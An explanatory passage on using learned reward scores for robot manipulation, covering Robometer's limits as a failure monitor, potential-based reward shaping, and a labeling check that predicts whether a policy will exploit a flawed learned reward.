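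For monitoring, these models can provide an extra alarm but shouldn't be the only one. Robometer did fairly well at detecting failures in 100 everyday attempts, such as moving a banana and folding a towel. But on precise manipulation, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* that Robometer correctly classified all 30 successes but only 6 of 30 failures, which is too few for a monitor to be of much use where a failure could hurt someone.

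Training is the most demanding use of a learned score because it pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score. The safest design I know of keeps a separate, trustworthy signal of success and uses the learned score only for potential shaping, as Event2Reward does. Potential shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so a robot gains nothing overall from a mistake that the score rewards, such as opening the wrong drawer. A bad score can still slow learning, and someone has to supply the success signal.

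If the learned score has to be the whole reward, Luo and colleagues suggest running the starting policy before training, having a person label the attempts, and checking whether any kind of mistake scores higher on average than the attempts it would replace. This check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, while a full training run took 5,040. At five seconds per label, that is at most 43 minutes of a person's time instead of seven hours. However, the check only covers mistakes that somebody has thought to look for.
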